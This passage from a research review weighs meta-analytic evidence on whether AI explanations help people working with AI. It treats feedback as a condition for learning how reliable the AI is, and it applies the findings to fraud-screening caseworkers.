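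Unlike the same team's earlier analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found larger gains over people alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). The researchers used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. They describe the finding as exploratory, and it again compares different experiments, so the explanations may not be the cause. The analysis also excluded simple classifiers. It may be relevant to rationales written by language models, but it provides little evidence about reason codes computed from a fraud score.

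### Explanations without feedback

Participants in most of these experiments never learned whether their answers were right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that only ten included conditions in which people received the correct answer after each case. A typical experiment lasted one session of about 30 cases, so participants had little chance to learn which reasons tend to accompany the AI's mistakes.

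When people had explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 (0.11 to 0.48). With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, though the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Feedback made no clear difference in experiments without explanations.

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations are useful only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. That conclusion is too strong for the evidence, because none of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. The few that provided feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. But the idea is plausible. A caseworker who clears a flag and never learns the outcome of the claim is in the same position as the participants without feedback, even if she has used the screen for years.
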